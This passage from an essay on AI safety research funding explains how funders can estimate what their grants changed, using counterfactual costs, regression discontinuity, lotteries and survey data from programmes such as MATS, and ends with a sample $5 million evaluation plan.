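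| Researchers whose grants have ended | They go back to their old topics | They stay while the evidence supports it |

Suppose that after a funding call for evaluation research, the share of winners' papers on evaluation rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while the share among applicants who narrowly missed rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Winning the money accounts for about 10 of the winners' 30 percentage points. The other 20 could come from new evidence or from the call itself, since the unsuccessful applicants had already planned projects to suit it. If the share also rose from 20 to 35 per cent among similar researchers who did not need the money, new evidence probably explains about 15 of those points and the call explains the other five.

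Funders already have much of this information in their rejected applications. They could give an outside researcher the topics, dates and scores under a confidentiality agreement. They could also ask every applicant what they would study with unrestricted money. If most would choose a different topic from the one they proposed, the funder is probably influencing their choice of topic.

### Getting a neglected topic studied

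A funder should find out why researchers avoid a topic before offering more grants for it. The topic may require data that only companies have, or researchers may have tried it and found that nothing worked. More grants won't fix either problem. The funder can ask a few people who considered the topic and chose something else, which would cost very little.

If the topic still looks promising, the funder should start with people whose work is already close to it. Suppose a two-year project on interacting AI agents costs $400,000. A game theorist might need three months and an extra $50,000 to prepare, while a researcher from a distant field might need a year and an extra $200,000. A budget of $6 million would pay for 13 game theorists or ten of the others. If 60 per cent of the game theorists and 20 per cent of the others kept working on the topic afterwards, funding game theorists would produce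 about eight long-term researchers instead of two.

Grants for changing research focus should cover the preparation as well as the research. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change focus. AI safety now has a few, such as BlueDot's career transition grants, but these are mainly for people entering the field. An interpretability researcher who wants to spend six months learning game theory may still have to present that study as a project with results.

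Funding also has to last to keep researchers on a new subject. The effects of the NIH calls faded within about five years, so after a single round of two-year grants, most recipients may return to their old subjects. A funder could set aside money for a longer period, such as six years, and say at the start that it expects to support the topic for that long. Paying for doctoral students would also help, because they have no old subject to return to.

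If a funder thinks the field is missing something but doesn't know what, it could put part of its budget into open grants on HHMI's terms. HHMI asks scientists to submit only their five best papers for renewal, which gives them little reason to produce many minor ones. Its scientists believe that the first review mostly checks whether they have started something uncertain. An AI safety funder could check for that after two years and leave the harder job of judging results until the fourth or fifth year.

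## Checking whether the money changed anything

To find out whether its money changed anything, a funder has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the money. Nobody can observe the latter, so the funder has to estimate it.

### Twenty projects at $100,000 each

Suppose a funder gives $100,000 to each of 20 projects, and all 20 teams finish. If 12 of the teams would have gone ahead anyway, using savings, a university salary or another funder's grant, the $2 million added only eight projects, at $250,000 each instead of $100,000.

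If each grant costs c and a share d of the funded projects would have gone ahead anyway, each project that happens only because of the grants costs c/(1 − d). The table shows how much the result depends on d, which is usually a guess.

| Projects that would have gone ahead anyway | Projects added | Cost of each added project |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | $125,000 |
| 8 | 12 | $167,000 |
| 12 | 8 | $250,000 |
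| 16 | 4 | $500,000 |
| 18 | 2 | $1,000,000 |

An error of two projects doubles the cost at the bottom of the table but changes it little near the top. Funders that back established teams with several other donors are probably nearer the bottom, so they would benefit most from a careful estimate.

The $1.2 million that went to the other 12 projects may still have done some good. If another donor would have paid for one of them, that donor can now fund something else. If a team would have done the work in the evenings without a grant, the grant may have brought its results forward by six months. An evaluator should record these effects separately instead of counting each project as either entirely due to the grant or unaffected by it.

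### Asking the grantees

The easiest way to estimate d is to ask grantees what they would have done without the money. They may know relevant facts, such as that they had another offer, but even honest grantees have to guess. They also have reason to please a funder they may need again, and satisfied grantees are more likely to reply.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, relies heavily on such answers. Fewer than half of its alumni responded to its 2024 survey. Of those who did, 54 per cent had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those asked about a publication, 78 per cent said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

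Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the effect look larger. Suppose 39 of every 100 respondents said "possibly" and meant a 20 per cent chance, while another 39 said "probably" and meant 70 per cent. The programme would then have added about 35 publications per 100 respondents, not 78. In the same survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

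### Just above and just below the line

A funder can better estimate what its grants changed by also following the applicants it rejected. It can compare applicants who just missed a grant with those who just got one, since the two groups should be much alike. Comparing all winners with all losers could overstate the effect of the grants, because the winners were probably stronger to begin with. Economists call the comparison of near misses and narrow winners a regression discontinuity design.

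1. Reviewers score every application before they know where the money will run out.
2. The funder pays for applications from the top down until it reaches its limit.
3. Years later, an evaluator compares the applicants just above that line with those just below it.
4. The evaluator subtracts the difference that the scores alone would predict. Whatever is left is the estimated effect of the grant.

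Suppose applicants who scored 71 got grants and later published 5.2 papers on average, while those who scored 69 got no grant and published 4.0. If each extra point is normally associated with 0.1 more papers, the difference in scores accounts for 0.2 of the 1.2-paper gap and the grant accounts for the other 1.0.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. The NIH doesn't always fund applications in order of score, so being above the funding line only makes a grant more likely. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the increase in output by the increase in the chance of a grant. If being above the line raises the chance of a grant by 80 percentage points and output by 0.8 papers, a grant adds one paper.

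Jacob and Lefgren also found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one more publication over the next five years. That is an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that the applicants would have published about 14 papers without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect was small because researchers who were turned down by the NIH often found money elsewhere. If a rejected applicant raised $1.4 million from other sources, the extra paper came from a difference of only $300,000. The result therefore shows that one grant changes little when there are many funders, but it doesn't show that research money achieves little overall.

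Grants to younger scientists seem to produce more research per dollar. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren found that a postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one more publication in five years, a 20 per cent increase for these less-published scientists. A fellowship costs far less than $1.7 million.

### Small grants to energy companies

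Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the same method on US Department of Energy grants to small companies and found much larger effects. Officials ranked the companies in each competition without knowing how many would win, so they couldn't place a favourite just above the cutoff. On average, a competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners.

A first-stage award of up to $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). For every 100 awards, 19 companies would raise venture capital, but ten of them would have done so anyway. At $150,000 per award, the grants would cost about $1.7 million for each of the nine additional companies.

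Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, adds that winners had about 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue than they otherwise would have. Patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250 per cent. The National Academies, reviewing her 2017 paper, put that increase at 30 per cent or more, so we can be more confident that patents rose than in the size of the increase.

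The second-stage awards, worth up to $1 million, did much less per dollar. They had no statistically significant effect on employment or revenue. Too few companies competed to accurately compare those just above and below the cutoff for winning, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, which if anything should have made the grants look more effective. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and those that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's account of her research.

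The first-stage effects were strongest for young companies that were short of money. The effect on patents fell by 20 per cent for each earlier award a company had won. Together with the NIH results, this suggests that an AI safety funder will usually add more with a first grant to someone who has no other backer than with another grant to a well-funded group. But results vary considerably between studies of this kind, as Saygitov (2014) notes in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, and none of these studies covers AI safety.

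Funders can also use the method to compare two ways of giving. The US Air Force ran some competitions on narrow topics and some open ones, in which companies could propose anything useful. NBER reports that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. A safety funder that runs both requests for proposals and open calls could check whether the same is true of its own grants.

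### Drawing lots

A lottery gives a fairer comparison than a funding line. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder funds the few that are clearly best and draws lots among the rest. Chance alone decides who wins the draw, so the evaluator doesn't have to adjust for scores, and the result applies to everyone in the draw instead of only those closest to the line. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have both used lotteries for some of their grants.

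A lottery turns away good people at random, which is the main objection to it. This is a real drawback if reviewers can tell which of the remaining proposals are better, but often they can't. One senior figure rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The ratings often changed by a point or more on a ten-point scale, and the two strongest performers had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

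The small number of applicants is a bigger problem. A lottery among grantmaking.ai's 91 endorsed applications, for example, would have produced only 33 winners and 58 losers. With groups that small, an evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 30 percentage points, such as 70 per cent of winners finishing their projects against 40 per cent of losers. Several funders may need to combine their results to detect smaller effects that are still valuable.

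### What training programmes publish

No AI safety funder or training programme appears to have published an evaluation with a comparison group in 2025 or 2026. In 2026, an evaluation specialist from outside the field checked 17 training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, and found no such evaluation. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, for example, said that 25 per cent of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. Another programme, ML4Good, responded by publishing its own assessment and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

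MATS publishes more than most, but its figures are still hard to use. Its late-2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS describes the results as evidence of the upper limit of its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Some cohorts had very few respondents, including one in which all four worked at AI safety organisations. For another cohort, MATS lists 94 per cent at safety organisations and 100 per cent at frontier companies, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. The surveys for a MATS retrospective on a 2024 extension programme are even less reliable because they were smaller, with 16 respondents to one and 18 to another.

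Even an accurate job count doesn't show how much a programme added. Suppose 100 alumni get safety jobs, and 60 would have got one anyway. If employers would have filled 30 of the other 40 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added ten researchers to the field. It may also have saved employers time by identifying good candidates, but an evaluator would have to ask employers about that separately.

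*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of participants in this part-time research programme became researchers who otherwise wouldn't have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher. The assessment discloses that the camp's organisers commissioned it and that Yagudin is a former participant. It had no comparison group, so the percentage depends on judging what each person would have done without the camp. If the true figure were 2 per cent, each added researcher would have cost $60,000 to $75,000.

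MATS already has most of the data a better study would need. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, roughly 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 got offers. Mentors ranked their own applicants, so an evaluator could compare people just above and below each mentor's cutoff, as Howell did within each competition. Much of the information about their jobs and publications is already public. MATS would need a legal basis for using old applications this way, but no one would have to accept a fellow chosen at random.

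MATS staff have objected to randomising places because their volunteer mentors want to choose whom they work with, and because results can take 6 to 18 months. Neither objection rules out comparing past applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. A better objection is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and this comparison would miss them. But exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. The comparison can therefore help decide whether to add or cut ten places, but not whether the programme should exist.

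### What grantmakers publish

A grant database shows where money went but not what it achieved. An outside evaluation still starts with one, because the evaluator needs a full list of grants to draw a fair sample.

According to Manifund, about 123 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, worth $4.9 million, are missing from its public database. If the missing grants were mostly failures or sensitive projects, a random sample of the rest would be misleading. The fund also stopped publishing payout reports, which explained its decisions. The last one covers May 2023 to March 2024. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 but had not published any of its grants by 1 November.

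Larger funders aren't necessarily easier to check. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. An evaluator should therefore save a dated copy of the database before starting. MATS staff say Coefficient has made several detailed assessments of their programme without publishing them. These may be good, but outsiders can't check their assumptions or learn from them. Outsiders didn't even have a list of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants.

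### Papers, downloads and faults

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a result. Every convenient measure misses something, and people will work to raise their score on a measure if their funding depends on it.

| Measure | What it can show | How someone could inflate it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The team finished and wrote up some work | Splitting one result into three papers | Ask experts to judge the team's best two |
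| Citations | Other researchers noticed the work | Citing oneself, or choosing a fashionable topic | Read a sample to see who relied on the result |
| Downloads | Machines are fetching the software | Automated tests that reinstall it repeatedly | Count separate projects that depend on it |
| Use by AI companies | The work may affect important models | Counting a mention or a trial as regular use | Ask which decision the company changed |
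| Faults found | The tool or researcher can find real problems | Reporting trivial or duplicate faults | Count serious faults that maintainers confirmed and fixed |

Download counts are especially easy to misread. A single project that reinstalls a library for 100 automatic tests a day produces about 3,000 downloads a month without adding a user. Low numbers can also mislead. A company may use a safety tool without telling anyone, and a well-maintained library may have few faults left because someone has already fixed them.

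Several funders may also count the same result. If researchers thank three funders in a paper, each funder can list it as an achievement, even if none of them was necessary. Howell couldn't link patents to particular grants either, but she only had to show that companies with grants got more patents than similar companies without them.

### An evaluation plan for $5 million

Suppose a funder has $5 million for individual researchers and small teams. It could make 100 grants of $45,000 and keep $300,000 for evaluation and $200,000 for running the programme. With 400 applications, reviewers might reject 220, fund the best 20 and judge the remaining 160 to be of similar merit. The funder would then award the other 80 grants by lottery among those 160.

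Before the draw, it should record:

- every reviewer's score and any ties to the applicant
- what the applicant will do if rejected, in an answer that reviewers can't see
- the applicant's other income and pending applications
- one sentence describing what a finished project would look like
- the applicant's consent to follow-up, whether or not they win

The funder should also publish its main measure and stopping rule, with a date, so that it can't choose a more flattering measure later. A sensible main measure is whether the applicant finished the proposed project, or something at least as useful, within 18 months. Judges who don't know which applicants got the money should decide whether each one met that standard.

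The evaluator should follow all 160 people in the draw, not just the winners. Paying each person $100 per survey for three surveys would cost $48,000. Public records could fill some gaps when people don't reply. The 20 best applicants need a separate review because they have no comparison group.

The first survey, after six months, would show who had started and what other money they had found. The main comparison would come at 18 months. A third survey in the fourth year could record slower results, such as a new organisation or a change of research direction, because the benefits of long grants can take that long to appear.

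If 65 per cent of winners and 50 per cent of losers finish, the grants have added 12 projects at $300,000 each. If that is the most the funder will pay per added project, it could continue when the gap is at least 15 percentage points, run another round when the gap is between 5 and 15, and stop when it is below 5, because each added project would then cost more than $900,000. With 80 people in each group, a programme whose true effect is 15 points still has roughly a one in ten chance of showing a gap below 5, so the funder could stop a programme that works.

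Before closing the programme, the funder should check why the gap between funded and unfunded applicants was small. If most unfunded applicants found money elsewhere and finished, other donors are already supporting this work, and the funder should support applicants those donors overlook. If neither group finished much, the projects may have been too hard or the grants too small, and the funder could test larger grants on a few teams before spending another $5 million.
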